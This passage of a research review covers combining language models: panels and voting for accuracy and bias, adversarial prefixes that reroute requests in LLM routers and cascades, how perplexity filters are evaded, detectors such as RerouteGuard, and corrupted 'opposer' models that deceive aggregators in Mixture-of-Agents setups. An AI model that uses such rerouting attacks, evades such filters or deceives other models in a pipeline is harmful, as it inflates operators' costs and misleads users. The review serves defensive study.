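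$$r = \frac{1/4}{1/12 + 1/4} = 0.75$$

Spiro found about the same correlation for the language models. A correlation of 0.75 therefore cannot show that the models' errors were closely related. The calculation does not show that the errors were unrelated either, because the models were better than random guessers. Spiro contrasts the models' figures with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier work, but that comparison holds only if the earlier work measured errors in the same way.

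The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated how likely events were, by an average of 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. Averaging the three would give an overestimate of 11 points, which is worse than using Claude alone. Combining the models would reduce some of their individual errors but leave this bias in place.

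### Fifteen models vote on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 305 multiple-choice questions, a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% correctly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the vote often missed it because the models that failed tended to choose the same wrong option, on average 87% of the time.

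The paper concludes that majority voting does not help, which is true in comparison with the best model. But the 15 models averaged only about 75% accuracy, and the vote beat 11 of them. Someone who did not know which model was best would have done better with the vote than with a model picked at random. The vote also gave Command R, at 58%, as much influence as Gemini, so some of the vote's shortfall may come from equal weights and not from shared errors. A vote among the four strongest models, which all scored above 85%, would help to separate the two causes.

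Some failures would have occurred with any provider. Several of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models did not receive, and one concerned a court ruling issued after their training. For these questions, supplying the relevant documents would help more than adding another model.

The study also found that models cluster by ability rather than by company. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. But this measure counts shared correct answers, so two accurate models would look alike even if they made different mistakes. The finding is therefore weaker evidence about mixing providers than the 87% figure.

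### Panels that reduced social bias

The strongest evidence for collaboration comes from Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration*. Like Nguyen and colleagues, they used questions that invite a stereotyped answer, although the right answer is that there isn't enough information. In one, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a taxi through an app, and the question is which was uncomfortable using the phone.

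Du and colleagues calculate a bias score by subtracting the share of answers that go against a stereotype from the share that follow it. If 25 of 100 answers are stereotyped, 15 go against the stereotype and 60 are neutral, the score is 0.10. A router trained on the answers of more than 50 open models picked the models most likely to answer each question neutrally. The researchers then connected the chosen models in different ways.

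| Layout, with seven models | Age bias | Average over eight kinds of social bias |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, each model reading all earlier answers | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Majority vote | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Debate until more than half agree | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Committee, in which one model drafts and the others vote | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The router's top-ranked model had an age bias of 0.25 on its own. The committee cut that bias by more than half, while the chain increased it. Du and colleagues had reported a similar fall, from 0.24 to 0.09, in a 2025 workshop abstract. However, debate needed about 27 times as much computing as one model, although running the models in parallel cut much of the waiting time.

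The chain's result partly reflects the order of the models. The router's first choice answered first and its last choice gave the final answer, so a longer chain ended with a worse model. When Du and colleagues reversed the order, age bias in the seven-model chain fell from 0.41 to 0.34. That is still higher than 0.25, even though the router's first choice now gave the final answer. The reversed chain is better evidence of amplification than the original, because it suggests that receiving six other answers made a relatively neutral model more biased.

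The absolute scores in the paper are harder to trust. It reports an age bias of 0.37 for a model picked at random, but the scores it lists for the individual models average about 0.16. Qwen2.5-7B on its own scores 0.06, lower than the committee's score. The models the router recommended had answered 91% of age questions neutrally, so they could not score above 0.09, yet the routed single model scored 0.25. The two sets of results may come from different questions or settings. The ranking of the layouts is probably more reliable than any comparison with a single model. In the paper's comparison with larger models, the committee averaged 0.095, and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.104 when prompted to answer again without bias.

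In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) found that how a panel combines its opinions can matter more than its size. They asked 18 language models whether news headlines were real. Half of the headlines were genuine, and in the other half the researchers had swapped the groups, for instance by replacing "men" with "women". They measured bias as how much more readily a model believed good news about one group than about another.

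On real headlines about ethnicity, all 18 models rated good news about white people as more believable than good news about African Americans. The average gap was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was still 0.24 when the researchers averaged the answers of eight models, as the averaging formula predicts when every model favors the same group. Some of the gap may reflect real statistics about income or health, which the test cannot separate from prejudice.

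Averaging models' answers mostly preserves biases in Abels and Lenaerts' figures, although they write that it can make them worse. On altered headlines about gender, only a minority of individual models had a statistically significant bias, whereas the combined answer did. The average bias was about 0.11 in favour of women for both the individual models and the combined answer. Averaging removed random variation, which made the existing bias easier to detect.

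Two changes did reduce the bias. Learning a separate set of weights for each topic lowered the ethnicity gap to 0.14 with language models alone. When the researchers also added people to the panel and chose the strongest language models, the gap fell to 0.04 and accuracy rose from 65% to 81%. Including people in a plain average left a gap of 0.21. The people were on average at least as biased as some of the models, but their biases were more varied, which helped the weighting method reduce the gap.

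Like the statistical predictor in the planted-bias experiments, this method needs examples with known answers. A bank has these for loans it granted but not for applicants it refused. If it mostly refused people whose income dropped during parental leave, it would have little data to correct that mistake.

### Why the studies disagree

As in the planted-bias experiments, the conclusions depend heavily on the baseline. The table compares three of the results above with those of a typical model and the best model.

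| Panel and measure | Panel | Typical single model | Best single-model option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law, 15-model vote, accuracy (higher is better) | 0.843 | 0.746 | 0.905 |
| Ethnicity headlines, plain average of eight models, gap in belief (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Stereotype questions, committee of seven, age bias (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

For the stereotype questions, the last column gives the router's first choice, and the doubts about the paper's single-model scores apply. For the headlines, Claude 3 Opus was the best model on ethnicity but not on other topics, so an operator would have to test its models on its own task to find the best one.

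The tasks also differ. Du and colleagues used questions that all have the same correct response, and their router selected models that already tended to give it. If most models on a panel are right, discussion can persuade the others. But in the headline study, every model leaned the same way on ethnicity. A system can also score well on the stereotype questions by always declining to choose between people. Du and colleagues left out the versions that contain enough information to choose, and they acknowledge that a neutral answer may be unhelpful when the evidence supports a specific one.

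Differences in instructions and measures probably explain why debate helped in one study and hurt in another. Du and colleagues asked their models to consider the other answers and choose the most suitable one, and ended the debate once more than half agreed. Ma and colleagues pushed the critic to disagree and ran three rounds whether or not the models agreed. They also counted any change of verdict as a fault, whereas Du and colleagues measured only the balance between stereotyped answers and their opposites. A debate that made answers less stable but no more stereotyped would therefore look harmful only on Ma and colleagues' measure.

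The baker's loan application is more like the headlines than the stereotype questions. The bank has to approve or refuse, neither answer is always right, and models from different companies may all be biased against irregular income. Before paying for a panel, the bank could change one detail at a time in past applications, such as the reason for a gap in income, and compare the panel's decisions with its best single model's.

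## Measurements of attacks on the router

An attacker can write requests designed to manipulate the system, unlike the requests used in the experiments on bias. In many systems, the router is the first component to read a request, and anyone who can control its choice can decide which model answers.

### Setting a threshold from a budget

The routers in most of these experiments choose between an expensive "strong" model and a cheap "weak" one. The router gives each request $x$ a score $S(x)$, which estimates how much the request needs the strong model, and compares it with a threshold $\tau$:

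$$\text{chosen model} = \begin{cases} \text{strong} & \text{if } S(x) \ge \tau \\ \text{weak} & \text{if } S(x) < \tau \end{cases}$$

The router's scores come from its training, but the operator sets the threshold to fit its budget. An operator that can afford the strong model for half of its requests scores a sample of typical requests and sets the threshold at the median score. Suppose six sample requests at the baker's bank score 0.20, 0.21, 0.22, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.60. A threshold of 0.23 sends three to each model. A request that scores 0.22 then needs only 0.01 more to reach the strong model, so when a router's scores are close together, a small increase can change which model receives a request.

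A threshold also suits only the kind of traffic the operator used to set it. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) found that when thresholds were based on questions from a public chatbot site, routers sent about 98% of exam and mathematics questions to the strong model. An operator could therefore exceed its budget without any attack if its customers began to ask about something else.

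### Control-plane integrity

Shafran and colleagues use the term "control plane", borrowed from computer networking, for the part of a system that decides which models run and what they receive. They define control-plane integrity as the property that hostile requests cannot subvert those decisions. If the operator's policy is to send at most a share $\varepsilon$ of its requests to the strong model, an attacker breaks the policy by submitting $q$ requests for which

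$$\frac{\text{number sent to the strong model}}{q} > \varepsilon$$

The formula does not include the answers. Most attacks on language models try to change what a model writes, for example by making the summariser describe the baker's income as stable. An attack on the control plane can succeed even if every answer is correct, and the answers may improve because a better model wrote them. A tester who checks only the answers could therefore miss the attack.

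An attacker might steer requests to the strong model to run up the operator's bill. Another might want the strong model at the weak model's price, which is possible when an application charges a flat fee and relies on its router to keep the average cost below that fee. This attacker needs good answers, so the text added to a request must change the router's choice without making the reply worse. Steering could also set up a different attack, for instance by sending chosen requests to a corrupted model in the router's pool.

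### One prefix for every request

Shafran and colleagues attacked four open routers from the RouteLLM project. The first compares a request with earlier requests where people had judged the models' answers. The second uses matrix factorisation, combining learned numerical descriptions of the request and of each model. The third is a classifier built on BERT, a small language model from 2018, and the fourth is a version of Llama 3 8B that rates a request's difficulty from 1 to 5.

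For each router, the researchers found ten short texts that the router scored as difficult, and tested each one as a prefix to every request. The test requests were 72 open-ended questions from MT-Bench, 100 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The researchers set the thresholds to send about half of the requests to the strong model. The table gives the share of requests that the strong model received before and after the attack, averaged over the ten prefixes.

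| Router | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to earlier requests | 81% → 100% | 43% → 94% | 52% → 99% |
| Matrix factorisation | 58% → 100% | 53% → 90% | 54% → 100% |
| BERT classifier | 67% → 100% | 47% → 100% | 56% → 100% |
| Llama 3 difficulty rating | 57% → 88% | 53% → 98% | 53% → 97% |

The prefix never moved a request from the strong model to the weak one, so an attacker could add it to every request without guessing which ones needed it. On MT-Bench, the routers already sent 57% to 81% of requests to the strong model before the attack, because the threshold was set using different questions. The increase in that share therefore understates the attack's success. For example, the similarity router's share rose by only 19 points, although the attack moved every request that it would have sent to the weak model.

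The answers did not get noticeably worse. On GSM8K, where the strong model was much better, accuracy rose from 44–50% to 63–67%. It changed little on MMLU, where the two models were about equally good. In a smaller test with GPT-4 as the strong model, GSM8K accuracy rose from 62–68% to 85–90%. Some replies remarked on the odd characters at the start of the prompt and then answered the question. Shafran and colleagues explain that language models, unlike the routers, are built to cope with noisy text.

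### Unfamiliar routers and commercial services

The results in the table assume that the attacker can see the target router's scores while searching for a prefix. Shafran and colleagues also tested prefixes on routers other than the one used to find them. On average, these prefixes rerouted 70% of the requests originally bound for the weak model, compared with 94% when the attacker had access to the target. On MMLU, the share ranged from 16% to 82%, depending on the pair of routers. An attacker who knows nothing about the target may therefore need several attempts, but each one requires very few resources.

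In late 2024, the researchers tried the same 40 prefixes on commercial routing services, using the MT-Bench questions.

| Service | Sent to the stronger model before | Effect of the prefixes | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% | Moved 79% to 91% of the remaining requests | About 1.7 times as high |
| NotDiamond | 82% | Moved 15% to 21% of the remaining requests, and 1% to 3% the other way | Not reported |
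| OpenRouter | 4% | Nine prefixes moved every request, and the rest moved none | More than 8 times as high when every request moved |

They excluded a fourth service, Martian, because it appeared to ignore the list of models they gave it.

NotDiamond's resistance is hard to judge from this test alone, because it already sent such a high share of requests to the strong model that an attack could add few more. A second test, with o1-mini as the strong model, is more informative. NotDiamond sent o1-mini 54% of the ordinary requests, and the prefixes moved only 13% to 16% of the rest. The reason for this resistance is unclear because the company does not publish its method. OpenRouter's all-or-nothing result is also unexplained. An average could be misleading there, because the typical prefix did nothing but an attacker needs only one that works.

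### Why plain instructions mostly failed

An attacker might try to reach the strong model by telling the router to treat a request as complex. Shafran and colleagues tested four wordings of this instruction, and the results varied by router. On the similarity router, all four moved every eligible MT-Bench request to the strong model. On the matrix-factorisation router, none moved any request to the strong model on any benchmark, and on GSM8K they had the opposite effect, sending that router's requests to the weak model every time. One wording had success rates of 98% to 100% against the BERT classifier.

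These routers score all the text they receive rather than following instructions in it, and a fluent sentence about complexity may resemble an easy request more than a hard one. Meaningless text often worked better. Random strings, chosen without any search, rerouted between 33% and 97% of eligible MT-Bench requests, though only 6% on one router with MMLU. The routers seem to score unfamiliar text as difficult.

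Routers can misjudge the difficulty of even ordinary requests. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) tested Amazon's commercial routers on different kinds of task. The router for Anthropic's models sent 64% of simple mathematics questions to the stronger model but only 7% of LeetCode programming problems. For Meta's models, the figures were 70% and 24%. The programming problems are generally harder, so these routers seem to have relied more on a request's topic or wording than on its difficulty.

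Plain instructions may be more dangerous when the router is a general-purpose language model that can follow them. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes users writing orders to the router in their messages as a real problem, and advises against feeding untrusted text to a router that is allowed to relax its own rules. GPT-5's router was also designed to take account of users' stated wishes. Plain instructions failed in 2025 against routers that only score text, so that result should not reassure an operator whose router can follow orders.

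### Raising cost and lowering quality

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, attacked the same four routers with different aims. One attack raises cost by moving simple requests to the strong model, GPT-4o. Another lowers quality by searching for text that the router scores as easy, which moves requests to the weak model, Mixtral 8x7B. This second attack hurts the person asking, so the assumed attacker is someone who intercepts requests on their way to the router, such as a dishonest routing service.

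The success rates below are for GSM8K and count only eligible requests, meaning those that would otherwise have gone to the other model.

| Router | Raising cost, scores visible | Raising cost, scores hidden | Lowering quality, scores visible | Lowering quality, scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 98.6% | 90.4% | 74.2% | 38.8% |
| Matrix factorisation | 99.2% | 62.8% | 94.8% | 77.4% |
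| Similarity to earlier requests | 89.6% | 79.4% | 71.4% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3 difficulty rating | 85.8% | 41.0% | 10.4% | 29.8% |

Raising cost was easier than lowering quality in most of these comparisons, but success depended as much on the router as on the attacker's goal. An attacker who could see the scores diverted 94.8% of eligible requests to the weak model on the matrix-factorisation router, but only 10.4% on the Llama router. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 38% to 15% with the matrix-factorisation router, close to the weak model's 14%, and hardly changed with the Llama router. On MMLU, the same kind of attack on the Llama router backfired, reducing the share of requests sent to the weak model from 50% to 32.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adding strange text makes a request look more complex, when the attacker needs it to look easy.

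A smaller test by Shafran and colleagues found the same contrast. They moved 67% to 78% of eligible requests to the weak model on the matrix-factorisation router but at most 5% on the Llama router. The agreement is useful, but both teams attacked the same four routers with much the same method, so it is weak evidence about other designs.

The columns for hidden scores may overstate what an outsider could do. The attack starts from example requests that stand-in routers had scored, and Zhang and colleagues used the four target routers as the stand-ins, even though they describe this attacker as knowing nothing about the router. A real outsider would have to use other routers.

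Some attacks succeeded without changing the score much. On the similarity router, the prefixes raised the estimated chance that the strong model would give the better answer by an average of only 1.6 percentage points, yet they moved 89.6% of eligible requests. On the matrix-factorisation router, the same estimate rose by 87 points. The similarity router's scores evidently lie very close together, as in the bank's invented sample, so an alarm triggered by sudden jumps in the score would miss the attack on it.

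The third goal, reaching a model with weaker safeguards, also succeeded often against some routers and rarely against others.

### What an attack costs the operator

If an operator plans to send half of its 100,000 monthly requests to a weak model at 1 cent each and half to a strong model at 10 cents each, its expected monthly bill is 50,000 × $0.01 + 50,000 × $0.10 = $5,500. The table applies the average attack success rates that Shafran and colleagues measured, 94% on a known router and 70% on an unfamiliar one.

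| Requests that carry the attack | Success rate | Sent to the strong model | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% | $5,500 |
| One in ten | 94% | 54.7% | $5,923 |
| All | 70% | 85% | $8,650 |
| All | 94% | 97% | $9,730 |

If one request in ten carries the attack, the bill rises by about 8%, which an operator could easily mistake for ordinary growth. Even an attack on every request cannot quite double it. If the strong model costs $r$ times as much as the weak one and the operator planned to use it for a share $\varepsilon$ of requests, moving everything to it multiplies the bill by

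$$\frac{r}{1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon r}$$

If half of the requests are planned for the strong model and it costs 10 times as much as the weak one, an attack that sends every request to the strong model multiplies the bill by 1.82. If only 5% are planned for it, the bill is multiplied by 6.9. Operators that save the most by routing therefore face the largest relative increase, which fits the large increase at OpenRouter, where only 4% of the requests had gone to GPT-4o.

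A flat fee shifts the loss to the operator. If the operator charges 7 cents per request, it earns an average of 1.5 cents on each request from an honest customer but loses 3 cents on each request that an attacker sends to the strong model. Its profit disappears once a third of all requests are successful attacks.

An operator could avoid the extra cost by raising the threshold until only half of all requests reach the strong model again, but its other customers would then get worse answers on average. If a fifth of the requests are hostile and all of these reach the strong model, only 37.5% of the honest requests can do so within the budget, instead of 50%. Applicants with complicated but honest files, such as the baker, could then get the weaker model because of somebody else's attack.

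### Newer experiments on cascades

The open routers in both studies come from a 2024 project, and the language models behind them are just as old. Shafran and colleagues also tested commercial services in 2024, while Zhang and colleagues tested only the open routers. The success rates may not hold for the routers that companies use in late 2026. Two other papers from 2026 extend the evidence to cascades, in which the weak model answers first. In both papers, the researchers attacked systems they had built themselves.

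Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Deferral*, used newer models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL families, which can answer questions about images. Their cascades call the strong model when the weak model's confidence falls below a threshold, which the operator sets from a target share, much as a router's operator does. The attacker replaces only the border of an image with a pattern that makes the weak model less certain. On one set of exam questions, the average probability that the weak model assigned to its own answer fell from 0.87 to 0.04 for Gemma and from 0.73 to 0.09 for Qwen.

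The same border also lowered two other measures of confidence, so an operator could not prevent the attack by keeping its choice of measure secret. The attacker needed access to the internal calculations of the weak model or a close relative, which is possible for open models like these. The tests used multiple-choice questions, and results might differ for long documents. Still, they make it unlikely that only old text classifiers have this problem. If the bank's cascade accepted scanned statements, an altered margin could send a simple file to the expensive model.

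An attack on a cascade can also lower its cost. *When Efficiency Backfires* tested text cascades in which a small language model decides whether to accept the weak model's answer. In one experiment, the attack made the weak model answer wrongly and made the decision model accept the wrong answers. Accuracy fell from 85% to 52.5%, while the average cost fell by 55% because the strong model received fewer requests. An operator monitoring only spending would therefore have mistaken the attack for a saving. The strong model's accuracy when used alone fell only from 91% to 84%.

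The attack text did less harm when the researchers reused it on a cascade of commercial models they could not inspect, but accuracy still fell from 93.5% to 76% with one text and to 74% with another.

### Filtering unnatural text

The prefixes look like gibberish, so an obvious defence is to reject text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. In one test by Shafran and colleagues, such a filter caught 97% of the altered requests and wrongly flagged 3% of the ordinary ones. They then repeated the search, also requiring the prefix's perplexity to be close to that of normal requests. At the same setting, the filter caught none of the requests with the new prefix.

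They conclude that the filter is not an effective defence. That is fair for stopping a determined attacker, but a filter still makes attacks somewhat less reliable, even when attackers know about it. The extra requirement lowered the average success rate across all four routers and the three benchmarks from 94% to 81%. For the BERT classifier on MMLU, the rate fell from 100% to 66%.

Zhang and colleagues used a simpler method to evade a perplexity filter. When they could not see the router's scores, they attacked with readable sentences, and the filter caught none of them.

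Stricter filters catch more attacks but also wrongly flag more harmless texts. *When Efficiency Backfires* measured this on news headlines. The strictest version of a filter that counts characters per token caught about 80% of attacks but flagged 45.5% of harmless texts. The strictest version of a filter that looks for suspicious patterns flagged only 6.5% of harmless texts, but caught about a quarter of the attacks. A bank would also have to check whose harmless texts are flagged. A filter for unnatural language could more often flag applicants who write imperfect English, which would introduce a social bias that the models did not have.

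Rewriting each request with another language model would probably remove strange text, but the extra model call would add cost to a system meant to save money. Rewriting could also lose details, as happened in the relay experiments. Taking a vote among several routers does not help much, because the routers share a weakness. When Zhang and colleagues used the majority decision of all four routers, attacks aimed at raising cost still succeeded in 99% to 100% of cases.

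### Watching for unusual users

Another defence is to monitor how often each user reaches the strong model instead of examining the text of their queries. An attacker who wants the strong model every time will use it far more often than most customers, however natural the prefix looks. Shafran and colleagues propose setting a separate threshold for each user, so that everyone reaches the strong model at about the same rate. This would limit how much one account can use the strong model without raising the threshold for everyone else.

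They did not test this idea, and they point out its weaknesses. Some people do ask harder questions, and the router has no history for new customers, so an attacker could open a new account for every request. The idea suits a subscription service with paying customers better than it suits the bank, where most applicants send one application and have no pattern to compare it with.

*When Efficiency Backfires* recommends monitoring how often a cascade passes requests to stronger models. The monitoring should flag drops as well as rises, since an attack on accuracy can make the cascade pass on fewer requests. It would be more useful combined with regular checks of a few of the weak model's answers, which could reveal a fall in quality that doesn't show up in the bill.

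### A trained detector

Zhang and colleagues built a detector, also called RerouteGuard, that screens each request before the router reads it. The detector is a small language model trained on pairs of requests to tell whether both belong to the same category, ordinary or altered. It compares a new request with four known ordinary ones and blocks it if most comparisons suggest an attack. The comparison seems important, because a version that judged each request on its own wrongly flagged more than 85% of ordinary exam and mathematics questions.

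In the main tests, the detector caught almost every attack and took 0.009 seconds per request, less than any of the four routers took to choose a model. The researchers tested it on prefixes that were not in its training data, but the same three attack methods produced both the training and test prefixes. The results are therefore stronger evidence that it can detect new examples of known attacks than that it can detect new kinds of attack.

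The detector's false-alarm rate is less certain because the paper gives different figures. The average is below 2.5% in the introduction and below 4% in the conclusion. In the main results, accuracy is so close to 100% that the rate on most test sets could hardly exceed 1%. The paper also reports 96% accuracy on a separate test of 11,421 difficult but honest questions. That implies a false-alarm rate of 4% if the test contained only honest questions, or 8% if half of the requests were attacks and the detector caught them all.

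The difference matters because attacks are likely to be rare. Suppose 100 of an operator's 100,000 requests are hostile and the detector catches every one. It would also block about 2,500 honest requests at a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, and about 4,000 at 4%. In either case, more than 95% of the blocked requests would be honest. Difficult requests, which most need the strong model, may be especially likely to trigger the alarm.

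Instead of blocking suspicious requests, a system could send them all to the weak model. This would remove the incentive for people who want the strong model cheaply, but it would give attackers who want to lower quality the result they want. For a loan application, sending the file to a person would be safer, if the bank has enough staff to handle the false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who adapt to the detector. None of the attacks succeeded when the attackers could see only the scores of the router and the detector. With full access to the internal calculations, between 26% and 32% succeeded, compared with 86% to 99% without a detector. The detector held up better against adaptation than the perplexity filter did. But the same team designed both the detector and the attacks, so a test by outsiders would be stronger evidence. Operators also have a reason to keep their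 trained detectors private, since an attacker with a copy could search for text that passes it.

### Routers that learn from their own decisions

All these attacks leave the router itself unchanged. Retraining a router on live traffic exposes it to a slower attack. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* warns that someone who can submit many requests and observe where they go might bias the router's next version. None of the systems it reviews addresses this risk, because all train on a fixed set of examples.

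The review also describes how the same loop can magnify an error without an attack. If a router rarely sends one kind of request to the model that handles it best, later training data will contain few examples of that model succeeding, and the new router will be even less likely to choose it. At the bank, files that mention parental leave might keep going to a model that handles them badly. Sending a small random sample of files to both models would give the next router some training data that doesn't depend on the previous router's choices.

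## Experiments with a corrupted model among those being combined

The attacks on routers used hostile requests and did not require a corrupted model. An attacker who controls one of the models in the pool can do damage even when every request is harmless. By the earlier argument about influence, a corrupted model has a fixed share in an average, but nothing limits its effect on an aggregator that reads free text. Two sets of experiments gave conflicting results on how much harm one corrupted model does when models exchange text.

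### Mixture-of-Agents

Mixture-of-Agents is a design that arranges separate models in layers. Each model in the first layer answers the request alone. Each model in the next layer reads the request and all the answers from the layer before, then writes a new answer. A single aggregator reads the last set of answers and writes the reply. If $x_1$ is the request and $y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,n}$ are the answers from layer $i$, the next layer's input is

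$$x_{i+1} = x_1 \oplus (y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,n})$$

where $\oplus$ means joining the texts together. The aggregator therefore never sees the first layer's answers, only what the later models made of them.

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested a system with two layers of three models and one aggregator. Their main task was 500 hard multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The six models in the layers received the passage and the correct option, and wrote hints that did not name it. The aggregator saw the question, the four options and the second layer's hints, but not the passage. Without hints, Llama 3.1 70B answered 46% of the questions correctly, and with honest hints it answered 97%.

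The researchers corrupted models in two ways. A "promoter" received a wrong option marked as correct and argued for it, just as an honest model would argue for the right one. An "opposer" also received the right option marked as incorrect. The researchers prompted it to argue against that option and allowed it to give explanations that did not match the passage.

### One corrupted model in six

The table shows the aggregator's accuracy with one opposer in the second layer. In some runs every model had the whole passage, and in others each had only its own excerpt.

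| Aggregator | Passage | Opposer reads the first layer's hints | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Whole | Yes | 87.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Split | Yes | 80.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Split | No | 68.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Split | Yes | 68.7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Split | No | 44.3% |

With six honest models, the system in the first row scored 97.4%, so one opposer lowered its score by about 10 points. The last row is the paper's headline result, a fall from 92.8% to 44.3%. That row combines a weaker aggregator, a split passage and an opposer that ignored the other models, each of which made the damage worse. An appendix gives the honest Mixtral system's accuracy as 97.2% instead of 92.8%, which would make the fall 53 points instead of 48.5.

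Misleading text did far more harm than missing information. When Wolf and colleagues removed the opposer's hint, and with it one excerpt of the passage, the Mixtral system's accuracy rose from 44.3% to 89.4%. An operator who strongly suspects one model is therefore usually better off dropping it, even if no other model has seen its part of the text.

The second task was AlpacaEval, which has 805 open questions. A judge model compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model, and the win rate, corrected for length, measures how often the judge prefers the new answer. The honest system had a win rate of 49.2%. Turning one second-layer model, Llama 3.1 405B, into a deceiver lowered it to 37.9%, about the same as the 38.1% that the aggregator achieves alone, so the system no longer benefited from using seven models.

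### Position and size

Wolf and colleagues also placed three opposers in different positions, with Llama 70B as the aggregator and the whole passage available to each model in the layers. Accuracy was 64% with all three in the second layer and 23% with all three in the first. Opposers in the first layer did more harm, despite being further from the aggregator, because those in the second layer first read three honest explanations, which weakened their own arguments. When the researchers withheld those explanations, opposers in the second layer reduced accuracy to 9%.

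The 23% result is worrying for anyone who relies on a later model to catch an earlier one's deception. All three second-layer models were honest and had both the passage and the correct answer, yet the aggregator did worse with their hints than with none. Their instructions probably contributed, because they told the models to consider the earlier explanations and not to state the answer directly.

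A larger aggregator helped on the passage questions. With one opposer and whole passages, accuracy fell from 98% to 72% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, but only from 99% to 92% with the 405-billion-parameter version. Most of the improvement came from going from 8 to 70 billion parameters. With three opposers among the six models, even the largest aggregator scored 43%. Size mattered less on AlpacaEval, where one deceiver lowered the score by 6.2 points with the smallest aggregator and by 4.5 points with each of the two larger ones.

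The paper also concludes that larger deceivers are more dangerous, but the evidence for a steady trend is weak. A deceptive 405-billion-parameter model lowered the AlpacaEval win rate the most, by 11.3 points. However, the 8-billion-parameter deceiver lowered it by 7.0 points, and the larger Mixtral by only 4.5. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

### Eight ways of combining models

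In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested many more systems. They started with five versions of Qwen2.5-7B, each trained on a different kind of data, and added one corrupted model. They corrupted it by prompting, altering its internal activations as it ran ("steering"), fine-tuning it on bad answers, or reinforcement learning with the reward reversed. They then combined the models in eight ways and tested each system on ten datasets covering safety, reasoning, knowledge, coding and instruction following.

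Systems that combine next-token scores or weights received only the fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained models, so the last two columns leave out prompting and steering to compare all eight methods fairly. The averages in these columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Largest average fall the paper reports | Change with fine-tuned model | Change with reinforcement-trained model |
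|---|---|---|---|
| Router based on a language model | 22% | −9% | −14% |
| Router based on a graph network | 35% | −14% | −12% |
| Debate | 5% | −6% | −2% |
| Feedback from other models | 7% | −7% | +11% |
| Average of next-token scores | None | +3% | +3% |
| Contrast of strongest and weakest models' scores | Not given | −4% | −7% |
| Merging weights only if performance improves | None | 0% | +1% |
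| Merging selected weight changes | 8% | −2% | −5% |

The same calculation gives maximum falls of 19% and 33% for the two routers and 6% and 7% for debate and feedback, close to the paper's own figures. Routers are still the most vulnerable in the restricted comparison, but by a much smaller margin. Steering caused the routers' largest falls, and nobody tested a steered model in the systems that average scores or merge weights.

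### Testing the influence argument

The steered model makes it possible to estimate how many requests each router sent to it, because on its own it solved none of the GSM8K school mathematics problems. The graph router's score on those problems fell from 0.738 to 0.260. If the other models did as well as before on the questions they received, the corrupted model's share was

$$1 - \frac{0.260}{0.738} \approx 65\%$$

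An even split among six models would have given the steered model 17%. By the same calculation, the language-model router sent it about 27% of the mathematics problems. On NLGraph, a set of problems about networks, the steered model also scored zero when used alone, but neither router's score changed, so they probably sent it almost no questions. This fits the prediction that a corrupted model's influence on a routed system depends on which requests the router sends it. It is unclear why a router trained on the models' past performance would send questions to one that always fails.

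The mathematics scores are a poor test of averaging because the fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained models solved 30% and 35% of the problems alone, about as many as the ordinary Qwen model's 33%. Programming is a better test because the reinforcement-trained model solved none of the HumanEval problems alone, while ordinary Qwen solved 94%. Adding the reinforcement-trained model to the average left the system's score at 85%, compared with 83% before. Yang and colleagues give each model in the average a fixed weight of one third, and this result supports the idea that a fixed weight limits the damage.

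Combining scores is not safe in every form, however. The contrast method takes the strongest model's score for each possible next token, $L_{\text{best}}$, and pushes it away from the weakest model's score:

$$L = L_{\text{best}} + 0.2\,(L_{\text{best}} - L_{\text{worst}})$$

These are raw scores, which are not bounded as probabilities are, so an extreme value from either model can change the result greatly. This system's mathematics score fell from 0.565 to 0.220 when the pool included the reinforcement-trained model. Yang and colleagues conclude that deeper forms of combination are more robust. That is true of averaging and of the cautious way of merging weights, but not of this method.

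### Corrupted models that seemed to help

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues used five models from different families. Adding a corrupted model raised scores in three of the eight settings. In one of them, adding a model with a harmful prompt raised the graph router's mathematics score from 0.569 to 0.791, although a model corrupted with the same prompt solved only 11% of the problems alone.

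The corrupted model's own answers can't explain such gains. In an even clearer case from the main experiment, the graph router's score on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, rose from 0.515 to 0.777 when the reinforcement-trained model was added. That model scored 0.377 alone, so the router must have changed how it divided questions among the honest models. Such a change could just as easily lower a score. Some of the reported falls may therefore come from adding any sixth model, corrupted or not, and a test with an honest sixth model would have shown how many.

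Yang and colleagues also found that prompting did less harm on average than other ways of corrupting a model, and they urge researchers to study those other methods. But their prompt told the model to answer wrongly only "from time to time", and the prompted model outscored ordinary Qwen on several datasets. Wolf and colleagues used only prompting, with far more specific instructions, and their opposers did much more damage.

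### Why the two studies disagree about text

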